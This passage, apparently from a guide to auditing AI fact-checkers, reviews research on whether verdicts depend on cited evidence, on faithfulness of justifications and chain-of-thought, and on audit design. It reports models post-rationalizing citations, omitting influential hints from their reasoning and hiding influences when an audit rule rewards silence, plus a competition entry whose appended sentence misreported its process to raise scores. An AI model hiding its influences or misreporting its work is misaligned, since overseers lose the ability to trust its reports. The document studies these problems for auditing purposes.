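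Even with all these records, nobody can prove that a web search was complete, but an auditor can prove that it was incomplete by finding one overlooked page that changes the verdict. An operator can also run the system on claims whose evidence is already known, as in the 20-claim comparison, and publish how often it finds all of that evidence. The system can also limit what it asserts to something others can check, by reporting "Five searches on 3 December found no page that gives Alder's country" instead of "no evidence exists".

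For a single important verdict, a second search can give a rough estimate of how many relevant pages are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If one search finds 12 relevant pages, an independent search finds 10, and 6 pages appear in both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The searches found 16 different pages, so they missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because search engines rank the same popular pages highly and two searches are never fully independent.

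## Did the verdict depend on the cited evidence?

A fact-checker can find all the relevant evidence and cite it correctly without basing its verdict on that evidence. If the judge answered from parametric knowledge and then cited passages that happened to agree, the published result would look the same as one derived from those passages.

This matters because what a judge model learned in training can be wrong or out of date. If the evidence doesn't affect the verdict when it agrees with that training, it may not affect the verdict when it disagrees either.

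Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this failure post-rationalization. By their definition, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the document was among those the model received
- the document supports the statement
- the document causally affected the statement.

An auditor can settle the first condition with a record of the evidence packet, and the second, citation correctness, by reading the cited document. The third depends on what the model would have produced with different evidence, so the usual test is to change the evidence and run the model again.

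### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions with citations. They gave it real questions from a public dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short cited statement from the model's answer, often just a name such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They ran the model again to see whether it would cite the altered passage for that statement. A bare phrase supports nothing, so they treated such a citation as a sign of post-rationalization.

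The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized. The figure is the share of reruns in which the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not a share of its ordinary citations. It leaves out the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the original statement did not reappear. It also doesn't show that the answer came from parametric knowledge, because the passage that really supported the statement was still available. The model could have taken the answer from that passage and cited the altered one as well.

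In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, with a stricter rule. Each sentence could have only one citation, so an altered passage counted only if the model cited it instead of the original. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

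Across three Wikipedia datasets, this happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the cited sentences. On a fourth dataset, drawn from web text, it happened for 2.9%. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers, did no better, and one was slightly worse on the web text.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the model without the planted words, a control that the original experiment lacked. For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of reruns. This high rate doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations, because the control rate was 100%, the researchers having selected these passages for having been cited. When only citations for the chosen statement were counted, the planted words accounted for 11 to 20 percentage points. Without such a control, it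 is hard to tell how much of the 55% in the original experiment the planted words caused.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a flagged citation could also have an innocent explanation. Once the altered passage contains the words, a model told to answer from the passages can reasonably cite it. They did not check by hand how often this explains the flagged citations.

Research on a model's internal workings makes it more plausible that a verdict does not depend on the evidence it cites. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied internal signals from one run into the other to find which ones changed how likely the model was to add a citation. One important signal was the same name appearing in both the question and the document. Strengthening the components involved restored more than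 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. They suggest that citing and answering may run in parallel, but they did not trace how the model produces its answers, and they studied only one small model in detail.

These experiments are good evidence that some models place citations partly by matching words. However, the models were answering questions rather than giving verdicts on claims, and the experiments tested where the citations went without testing where the answers came from.

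### Removing the cited evidence

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test verdicts directly. Their procedure, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, has four steps:

1. Give the model a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It returns a label and the sentences that it cites as evidence.
2. Delete the cited sentences.
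3. Give the model the same claim with the sentences that remain, and delete whatever it cites this time.
4. Continue until the model has answered after each of four rounds of deletion.

The researchers used only claims labelled *supported* or *refuted*. A model that relies entirely on the evidence should switch to *not enough information* when the evidence is deleted. Its accuracy against the original labels should therefore fall to zero. A model that still scores well after the deletions fails the test.

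Three scores summarise the results. If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies after each round, then:

- **immediate sensitivity** = 1 − a₁/a₀
- **end-state retention** = 1 − a₄/a₀
- **ideal offset** = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4.

All three are reported out of 100, and higher is better. The name "end-state retention" is confusing, because a high score means the model retained little of its accuracy.

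On FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B has an accuracy of 83.08% when it sees all the sentences. Its immediate sensitivity of 43.79 means that it keeps 56.21% of that accuracy after the sentences it cited first are deleted, so its accuracy falls to 46.7% (83.08 × 0.5621). Its end-state retention of 67.85 means that its accuracy is 26.7% after the fourth deletion.

The same calculation for the other models gives the accuracies in the third and fourth columns.

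| Model | Accuracy at the start | After first deletion | After fourth deletion | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 43.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 54.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% | 66.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 75.15 |

GPT-4o-mini is the most accurate of the four models, but its verdicts depend less on the cited sentences than Qwen's or Gemini's do, so accuracy is a poor indicator of dependence. At most 2.98% of verdicts for any model and dataset switched between *supported* and *refuted* during the deletions, so accuracy fell almost entirely because the models abstained.

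On the scientific and COVID-19 claims in the other datasets, the first deletion had a broadly similar effect, but by the fourth deletion all four models had lost more than 92% of their initial accuracy. FEVER's claims are about subjects on Wikipedia, so the models probably saw many of the facts in training. Wikipedia articles also repeat information, so good evidence could remain after a deletion.

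All these models are small or date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have more parametric knowledge, which could make their verdicts depend less on the cited evidence. But they also follow instructions better and may abstain more readily when told to use only that evidence.

### Training a model to abstain

Deng and colleagues also propose a training method, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL). Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model many claims with their evidence and trains it to return the right label. REAL uses each claim twice. With all the sentences, the correct output is the label and the annotated evidence. With the evidence deleted, it is *not enough information* and no citations. The training loss, which the model learns to reduce, adds the two tasks together:

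loss = −log P(correct label and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P(*not enough information*, no evidence | claim, sentences without the evidence)

The second task needs sentences that contain no evidence, but annotators often mark only enough evidence to settle a claim. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other models search for evidence the annotators had missed, and added the sentences that at least two of them selected to the marked evidence.

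They trained Llama-3.1-8B both ways on FEVER and tested it on four datasets. Each cell shows accuracy, then immediate sensitivity.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.18% / 10.75 | 95.66% / 99.06 |
| SciFact | 90.04% / 9.77 | 89.39% / 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45% / 3.92 | 74.86% / 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | 87.91% / 9.24 | 88.90% / 92.64 |

The two versions are almost equally accurate on FEVER, so nobody could have predicted from their accuracy how differently deleting the cited evidence would affect them. The deletion reduces accuracy to about 86% for one version and 1% for the other.

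The contrast slightly exaggerates the role of parametric knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning used no claims labelled *not enough information*, so the model had no practice in abstaining and probably learned always to choose a side. Guessing between two labels would not produce 86% accuracy, though, so the model must also have used parametric knowledge, evidence it had not cited, or clues in the wording of the claims.

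REAL loses the most accuracy on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, where it is 9.6 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. Part of this loss may be acceptable. The ordinary model was still 81% accurate after the sentences it had cited were removed, so few of its correct verdicts needed them. If a correct verdict must also cite at least one annotated sentence, REAL does better, by 69% to 62%. But some of that gain comes from the extra evidence labels. A model trained with those labels and without the deletions reached 84.8% accuracy, and 74.9% on the stricter measure. Teaching the model to abstain therefore lowered accuracy by about ten points and the stricter score by about six.

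REAL trains a model on almost the same deletions that the evaluation uses, so a high score on FEVER is unsurprising. The results on the other three datasets are more impressive because the model had not trained on them. Even so, they show only that the model needs suitable evidence to be present before it gives a verdict. It could still take the label from parametric knowledge and use the evidence only to decide whether to abstain.

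### What a surviving verdict proves

It is tempting to conclude that if a verdict survives the removal of its citations, the citations were not the reason for it. Spelled out, the argument has six steps:

1. The judge returned a verdict and cited certain passages.
2. Without those passages, the judge returned the same verdict.
3. The remaining passages do not establish the verdict.
4. The second verdict therefore came from something other than the evidence, most likely parametric knowledge.
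5. The first verdict came from the same source as the second.
6. The cited passages were therefore not the reason for the first verdict.

Step 3 often fails because evidence is redundant. If two pages place Alder in France and the judge cites one of them, the judge should still return *supported* after that page is deleted. Deleting evidence over several rounds helps, because the judge will probably cite the second page next, and that page is then deleted too. Accuracy after the fourth round is therefore better evidence of parametric knowledge than accuracy after the first. For Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER, accuracy falls from 46.7% after the first round to 26.7% after the fourth.

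Poor citing has the same effect. The judge may use one sentence and cite another, so deleting the cited sentence leaves the important one in place. This is probably common for Llama-3.1-8B, which cited only 69% of the annotated evidence sentences in the first round. The citation is then wrong, but the verdict may still rest on the evidence.

Deleting the annotated evidence instead of the cited evidence doesn't reliably avoid this, because annotations are incomplete too. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that no one can guarantee that all the supporting evidence is gone. For a single verdict, a person can check by reading the remaining passages. This takes a few minutes for a packet of eight passages but is impractical for thousands of claims.

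Another problem with step 4 is that every reader uses some background knowledge. If Mira had been born in Paris, a judge could return *supported* without a passage stating that Paris is in France, as any competent person would. Removing the passage about Mira's birth is a fairer test because no reader could be expected to know where she was born. The auditor therefore has to decide what background knowledge the system may use before running a removal test. If the auditor allows none, some correct verdicts will count as failures.

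Deng and colleagues offer some direct support for step 4. They compared Llama's internal state just before it answered with its state when it had only the claim. As they deleted evidence, the first state generally moved towards the second, while the state of a model trained with REAL moved less. The effect was small on SciFact, where the measure of alignment rose from 0.427 to 0.456, and the results on Climate-FEVER did not clearly separate the two models. Some movement is also expected, since an input with less evidence is more like an input with none.

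Step 5 is the weakest because a judge may have read and used the passage, then fallen back on parametric knowledge only when the passage was gone. Similarly, someone who looks up a half-remembered phone number has still used the directory, even if they could have managed without it. When the relevant information in a cited document changes, Wallat and colleagues expect a faithful model either to change its statement or to reach it another way, for example through other evidence or its memory. An unchanged verdict therefore doesn't rule out a faithful citation.

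The test does support a weaker but useful conclusion. If the verdict stays the same after all the evidence for it is removed, the system would have given that verdict even if it had found no evidence for it. The citations may be accurate, but requiring the system to find evidence did not protect the reader from an unsupported verdict.

### Changing what the evidence says

Altering a passage avoids some of these problems. If the auditor changes "Alder is a city in France" to "Alder is a city in Belgium", a judge that follows the evidence should return *refuted*, while one that uses the passage only as a reason not to abstain would still return *supported*. The auditor has to change every passage that gives Alder's country, or the packet will contradict itself.

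*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* used this approach on seven models. The researchers first asked each model for several verdicts on each claim without evidence, to see what it answered and how consistently. They then supplied evidence that GPT-4o had altered by swapping key names or reversing the meaning.

On claims the models had consistently judged correctly without evidence, DeepSeek-v3 kept its verdict in 72% of cases after seeing the false evidence, GPT-4o-mini in 40% and Llama 3 8B in 30%. On claims they had consistently judged wrongly, accurate evidence corrected DeepSeek-v3 in only 41% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 25% and Llama 3 8B in 31%. GPT-4o-mini therefore abandoned 60% of its correct verdicts when given false evidence, but only 25% of its wrong ones when given accurate evidence. One possible reason is that GPT-4o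 wrote the false evidence specifically to contradict the original, whereas the accurate evidence may have settled the claim less directly.

These results show that a model's verdict can depend on the evidence for one claim but not for another. A model's average score can't establish whether a particular verdict was faithful, so the auditor has to test that verdict.

Dependence on the cited evidence is not always desirable. A model that changes its verdict to match every altered passage will also repeat the errors of a false web page. The prompts in this experiment allowed models to use their own knowledge, so a model that kept a correct verdict after a passage was altered was still following its instructions. An operator who wants outsiders to be able to check verdicts has a good reason to require strict dependence on the evidence, but the system then needs better sources.

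For the Acme claim, an auditor with access to the judge could both remove and alter passages over four short runs. The table is for a packet with the three necessary passages and one irrelevant one.

| Change to the packet | Verdict if the judge relies on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Remove every passage | *Not enough information* |
| Remove the passage about Alder | *Not enough information* |
| Move Alder to Belgium | *Refuted* |
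| Remove the irrelevant passage | *Supported*, as before |

The last run is a control. If the verdict changes there too, the judge is probably reacting to any change in its input, and the other results mean little. Repeating each run a few times would show how much the verdict varies by chance.

### Scoring the influence of each passage

Removal tests usually treat the cited passages as a group. Other methods estimate how much each passage contributed. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures how far the probability of the original verdict falls.

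This method also fails when the evidence is redundant. Suppose two pages place Alder in France, and the judge gives *supported* a probability of 0.9 if it has at least one of them and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing either page alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both pages score zero even though the verdict depends on having at least one of them.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, solve this problem by averaging a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. Whichever of the two pages comes first raises the probability by 0.8, and the second adds nothing. Each page comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.4. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses such scores to select passages, finds leave-one-out less accurate but reasonable when computing power is limited.

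The number of combinations doubles with every passage, so most methods test only a sample. LIME removes random groups of passages and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, apply both to fact-checking. They keep the claim fixed and remove pieces of evidence, which gives

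prediction ≈ sum of the contributions of each piece of evidence + baseline.

The baseline is the part of the prediction that no piece of evidence explains. It may reflect the wording of the claim, knowledge stored in the model's parameters, or a bias toward one label, and the method can't separate these.

The researchers had trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to check claims. On one dataset with only two labels, its *refuted* verdicts came mainly from relevant evidence, but its *supported* verdicts came mainly from the baseline. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that the model was returning *supported* whenever it found nothing to refute the claim. A correct citation attached to such a verdict could therefore have had almost no effect on it. Evidence had much more influence on Llama 3.1 70B, although the researchers were limited to 100 samples per claim for that model,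 compared with 500 for the smaller ones.

The scores were evaluated by mixing relevant evidence with irrelevant passages and checking whether the method gave the relevant ones more weight. SHAP did better than LIME in 54% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the measure. This is an imperfect test of faithfulness, because a faithful method should give a high score to an irrelevant passage that swayed the judge, but the test would count that as an error.

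ContextCite (2024) applies the idea behind LIME to text generated by a language model. It removes random parts of the context, records how the probability of the original response changes, and fits a linear formula in which most parts have zero weight. Its successors mostly aim to reduce the computation required. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores more efficiently, and TracLLM searches long contexts for the influential parts.

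Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested these three methods and a fourth, TokenShapley. They trained three models on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared how each method ranked the same passages before and after training. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores from the three methods that rely on the probability of the response tended to fall after training. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that it supports the response but contains something the model already learned.

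Trinh and colleagues consider the lower score a failure because a supporting passage should keep its score. For an auditor who wants to know what caused a verdict, the lower score may well be correct, since the model no longer needed the passage. The more serious problem is that the scores can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. When the researchers adapted the methods to identify which passages came from the training documents, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor can more simply find out whether the model could have reached a verdict alone by comparing it with the verdict the model gives without any evidence.

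The amount of computation is a problem mainly for long contexts. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that one can estimate the leave-one-out score of every token (a word or part of a word) with a number of model evaluations that depends on the permitted error ε and not on the length of the prompt. The number grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε. For an error of 0.01, this is roughly 200 times a fixed constant, whether the prompt has 10,000 tokens or 100,000. The proof assumes that the combined effects of removing many tokens shrink quickly, which Liaw and colleagues found plausible in tests on a one-billion-parameter model. Their method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an outsider couldn't use it on a closed model.

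A typical fact-checking packet is small enough to audit without these shortcuts. With eight passages, leave-one-out takes nine runs, including one with the full packet. Exact Shapley values take 256 runs, one for each combination of passages. That is far too many for every claim a system checks, but practical for a disputed verdict. If the judge doesn't reveal probabilities, the auditor can repeat each run and count the verdicts, which multiplies the number of runs.

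## Does the written justification match the decision?

Removal runs show which passages changed a verdict, but the written justification may name different ones. Before comparing the two, an auditor has to decide what the justification is for, because the same paragraph can serve as a summary, an argument and a report, and can fail as one without failing as the others.

For the Acme claim, a summary restates the three passages. An argument adds the inference that Acme's founder was born in France. A report describes how the model decided, for example that it combined these three passages and would have abstained without the one about Alder. A reader can check the summary by opening the sources and the argument by asking whether the conclusion follows, but checking the report requires experiments on the model.

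Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it matches what produced the output. Suppose the judge returns *supported* for any claim about a founder when the packet includes the company's own website, and that this produced the Acme verdict. The written justification, with its three passages and conclusion, would still be a sound argument. But it would be a false account of how the judge reached the verdict, because the judge would have returned the same label if Alder had been in Belgium. A faithful explanation would be "I returned *supported* because the company's website was in the packet", which is a very poor argument for the claim.

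Grading schemes often measure only plausibility. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026) collected 5,170 French and 3,555 German claims and had language models write justifications for verdicts that fact-checkers had already published. They graded the justifications on correctness, coherence and completeness. Because the models hadn't decided the verdicts themselves, a justification could earn full marks without describing any decision by the model.

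### Before the verdict, after it, or in the same reply

A language model writes its output one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what came before. A justification written after the verdict therefore can't have caused it. The justification may still describe the decision accurately, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. Writing it afterwards makes it easy to keep it consistent with the verdict, and the result can be a good argument, but the model may also argue for a wrong verdict in the same way.

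If the reasoning comes before the verdict, it can influence the verdict, and an auditor can test whether it did by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. But this order doesn't guarantee that the reasoning has any influence or that the reader sees all of it. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer et al., 2026) describes a competition task on numerical claims in which each claim comes with 20 lines of reasoning from GPT-4o-mini. Entrants train a second model to rank them and take the verdict from the top-ranked one. Someone who reads only that one doesn't learn how many of the other 19 reached a different verdict.

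Many systems return the justification and verdict in one reply. The model still writes one before the other, so the auditor needs to know the order of the fields. Even when the justification comes first, the verdict doesn't have to follow from it, as the Labor Day case showed.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

Systematic tests of chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, date mainly from 2023. Lanham and colleagues took the reasoning of early Claude models and cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that step. This work, and experiments by Turpin and colleagues the same year, showed that the reasoning need not reflect what produced the answer. Those models are long obsolete, and developers now train reasoning models to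 think at length before answering.

In later tests, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Yanda Chen and others found in 2025 that reasoning models rarely mention hints that influenced them.

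Reasoning models may still be an improvement. In *Lie to Me*, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though the test used only one kind of hint. The choice of hint can matter a great deal. Cornish and Rogers found that, on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this carries over to fact-checking, a judge might well leave out a published rating that pointed it to the right verdict, making a copied verdict look independent.

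*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* also describes a 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that examined a model's internal signals instead. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read these signals, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning, and probes applied afterward did better. So even the complete written reasoning may not be the best evidence of what determined an answer. Outsiders can't use probes on a closed model, but they can run the hint test on a judge by adding a line to the packet such as "A well-known fact-checker rated this false."

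### How the audit rule changes the explanation

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked newer models how much each part of the input had influenced their answers. They tested three Qwen models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 on 200 problems from each of four datasets. In HotpotQA, the dataset most like an evidence packet, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which are relevant.

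The audit tests how accurately the model reports what influenced its answer. The model answers a question, then rates the importance of each factor from 0 to 1. The auditor changes or removes one factor at a time and reruns the question, normally three times per factor. A factor's measured influence is the share of its reruns in which the answer changes. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the ratings and the measured influences.

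In one case, Helen did badly on the maths part of a job interview and John did well. When asked who was good at maths, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and rated the influence of gender and qualifications on its answer at zero, but changing either one changed the answer. Rewording the question, which the model had rated at 0.1, also changed the answer. Changing the two factors it had rated highest, at 1.0 and 0.7, made no difference. The model's report scored 0.14.

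The models' reports scored an average of 0.965 on maths problems, 0.783 on HotpotQA, 0.709 on questions about social bias and 0.458 on questions that need several background facts. A report that rates every factor at 0.5 contains no information, but it always scores at least 0.75 because no rating is off by more than 0.5. The models' average report was therefore less accurate than this uninformative one on the last two datasets.

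The measurement has a weakness too, because it counts any difference in the text as a changed answer. In one HotpotQA case, the model answered that the text did not give the requested figure, and changing any of the ten paragraphs altered its answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer depended on all ten, but the model may only have reworded its refusal. A fact-checker that chooses from four fixed labels wouldn't have this problem.

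Reruns cost money, so an auditor usually can't test every factor. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the auditor concentrates on the factors that the model rates as important, the model can score higher by hiding its influences. A factor rated at zero never gets tested, while testing a factor lowers the score even if the rating is true, because a few reruns give only a rough estimate of the factor's influence.

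Suppose two passages each change the verdict in half of all possible reruns, so the true rating for each is 0.5. The auditor can test one of them with three reruns. The verdict can't change in exactly half of three reruns, so even the true rating has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.083. A false rating of 0 adds 0.25 to that error. The table shows the expected score, where 0 is best.

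| Ratings | Auditor picks by reported importance | Auditor picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both, which is true | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| 0 for both | 0, because the auditor tests nothing | −0.333 |

Silence does better than honesty under the first rule and much worse under the second. Zhang and colleagues propose a mixture of the two, in which the auditor reserves part of the budget for tests that don't depend on the ratings. In this example, honesty does better than silence once that part exceeds 25%. They find that 10% is enough in almost all their data, but this example needs more because both passages have the influence that is hardest to measure.

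They confirmed the effect with a program that calculates the best-scoring report from measured influences.

| Audit rule | Factors reported truthfully | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | 63.1% | 36.9% hidden |
| The same, with a bonus for reporting factors | 36.5% | 63.1% exaggerated |
| Independent of the report | 100% | None |
| 10% of the budget independent of the report | About 98% | A few still hidden |

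The first row is probably worse than it looks. With the bonus, the program exaggerated factors that had no influence, which made up 63.1% of the total. Without the bonus, it had reported exactly the same share truthfully. The truthful ratings in the first row were therefore probably zeros for irrelevant factors, and the program had hidden nearly every factor that mattered.

Evidence from real models is weaker. When the researchers listed several possible reports with the expected reward beside each, the models almost always picked the one with the highest reward, whether or not it was honest. This mostly shows that they can find the largest number in a list. Without the listed rewards, they adapted much less, although repeated rounds with feedback moved them in the predicted direction. The result is most relevant to developers who might train models on audit scores.

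If a justification cites three of eight passages and the auditor removes only those three, the auditor will miss any uncited passage that influenced the judge. The auditor should therefore use some of the removal runs on passages picked at random from the whole packet.

### QRAFT and the professionals

A full fact-checking article has more room for an argument than a short justification does. For *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025) interviewed four experts from leading fact-checking organisations about what such an article needs. The experts wanted it to explain where the claim came from and why the evidence leads to the verdict, and to let readers confirm everything from the listed sources. One expected that a model would summarise the evidence and present the summary as the explanation. Another had seen models invent arguments for a verdict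 that the evidence contradicted.

The researchers then built QRAFT, which takes a claim, a verdict and the evidence, and divides the writing among three model roles. A planner extracts the relevant points from each source and makes an outline. A writer turns the outline into a draft, which the planner can send back up to five times. An editor then sends the writer ten questions about unclear passages and a list of changes, for up to five rounds. GPT-4o-mini did the planning and writing, and GPT-4o did the editing.

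The researchers evaluated QRAFT in two ways. A model judge rated articles on 1,227 claims. The fact-checkers rated articles on 12 climate claims without knowing who or what had written them. All ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Writer | Presentation of evidence, model judge | Presentation of evidence, experts | Fit to publish, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with a single prompt | 4.11 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
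| Storm, a system for Wikipedia-style articles | 4.32 | 3.29 | 2.00 |
| QRAFT | 4.56 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Human fact-checkers | not rated | 4.79 | 4.83 |

With only 12 claims, the small differences between QRAFT and the single prompt mean little, but the gap between the machines and the human writers is large. The model judge's score for QRAFT's evidence was close to the experts' score for the human articles, so the judge apparently missed what the experts disliked.

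The experts' main complaint was that QRAFT's articles lacked an argument. For a claim that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural, the article gave the amount that comes from burning fossil fuels but didn't connect it to the human-caused share in the atmosphere, so it didn't refute the claim even though the figure was relevant. The experts added that a complete draft saved them little time because they would have to check all of it, though it gave them ideas for structure. These are 2024 models, and current ones probably write better arguments.

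### The CheckThat! 2026 article task

In 2026, the CheckThat! competition introduced a shared task in which entrants received 1,158 claims with verdicts and source documents, and had to write articles with citations. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the scoring. An entailment model compares each three-sentence chunk with the human article, in both directions. A very small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, checks whether each cited source supports its sentence. Coverage is the share of supplied sources that the article cites at least once. The final score is the mean of the four measures.

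| Entry | Match with human article | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1st of 11) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| UTS (2nd) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| DS@GT (3rd) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| SourceMinds (8th) | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

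The UTS entry builds its articles from a template, with no prose from a language model. Each article has an opening sentence, one sentence per source that begins "According to" and quotes a line from the page, and a conclusion. The articles contain no argument beyond the verdict the organisers supplied, yet the entry came second. Galat and Rizoiu also tried having language models draft the articles, and every version scored lower than the template.

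The citation scores are hard to take literally. A page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but the small judge accepted only about 30% of the UTS citations. This is partly because some pages were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, but the judge probably also rejects many good citations.

Coverage is easy to inflate because the scorer checks only whether a document's address appears in the article, although the official description, CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3*, defines coverage as the share of evidence that the article cites correctly. The DS@GT team used a program to leave out documents that seemed empty or off-topic, then appended a sentence stating that these sources "were consulted but could not be accessed". *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* openly explains that this was done to raise the scores. The writing model never received those documents, and the program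 read at most the first 256 tokens of each to judge its relevance. The appended sentence therefore misreported the process, but the scorer still gave credit for it.

In a test on 200 claims, giving the writing model the verdict also raised the match between its articles and the human ones only slightly, from 0.298 to 0.311. The measure is evidently not very sensitive to whether the model is given the verdict it should argue for.

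SourceMinds, the system of Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, puts more effort into support for individual sentences. It selects ten short passages, with at most two from any source. Qwen2.5-32B turns them into a plan of three to six points with exact quotations, then writes an article of 250 to 450 words. If the draft has too few citations or sources, or an uncited factual sentence, the same model revises it. An entailment model then audits the citations in three passes:

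1. The program deletes citations to addresses outside the supplied evidence.
2. For each uncited factual sentence, it finds the three most similar passages and adds a citation if one entails the sentence with a score above 0.5.
3. Where a sentence has several citations, it deletes any that the others make unnecessary.

Hasan and colleagues describe the audit as removing unsupported citations, but none of these passes deletes a sentence's only citation, even when the source doesn't support the sentence. Such a citation stays unless the earlier revision catches it. The second pass also adds citations after the sentence is written. The program chooses a passage because it entails the sentence, whether or not the writer used that passage, so the citation doesn't reliably show where the sentence came from.

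The system beat the baseline on all three citation measures but matched the human article less closely. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to the system's articles supporting their sentences one by one without reproducing the reasoning from evidence to verdict. Length probably contributes, since the human articles average 2,105 words and a text a fifth as long can't match most of their content. The system also instructs the model to report any conflict between the evidence and the supplied verdict instead of explaining it away, which is a sensible protection that the competition doesn't reward.

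### When a valid argument is enough

A good reply to much of this is that a verdict is warranted if the cited passages are accurate and the verdict follows from them, whatever happened inside the model. Nobody rejects a mathematical proof because its author first guessed the theorem. On this view, an auditor needs only a valid argument from the evidence. The expert who asked Sahnan and colleagues for articles that readers can verify from the sources wanted something close to this, and few of the fact-checkers in the earlier interviews raised faithfulness.

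The reply holds for judging a single verdict. The auditor has to confirm that the sources contain what the justification attributes to them, that together they establish the verdict, and that no other evidence overturns it. None of these checks depends on how the model decided, though the last requires the packet and the search record as well as the justification. The justification also has to make its argument explicit. If the argument relies on one source being more reliable than another, it has to include a reason that a reader can check.

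The reply fails when we want to know how the system will handle the next claim. If 90 of the first 100 claims about founders are true, the judge that returns *supported* whenever the packet includes the company's website will get those 90 right, and each verdict can have a sound argument. An auditor who checks five verdicts at random has a 59% chance of finding nothing wrong, whereas a faithful report of the first decision would have revealed the rule. If the operator then applies the system to viral rumours, half of them false, the judge will be right only half the time.

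An organisation deciding whether to adopt a fact-checker faces this second question, as does any reader who trusts verdicts without checking them. An auditor can answer it even without faithful reports. Moving Alder to Belgium in the packet would expose the same habit, whatever the justification said. Imperfect self-explanations can also help. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Mayne and colleagues that such explanations carry some information about how a model will behave. An auditor can treat the reasons in a justification as hypotheses and test them by changing the evidence.

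## Records that let someone else repeat the check

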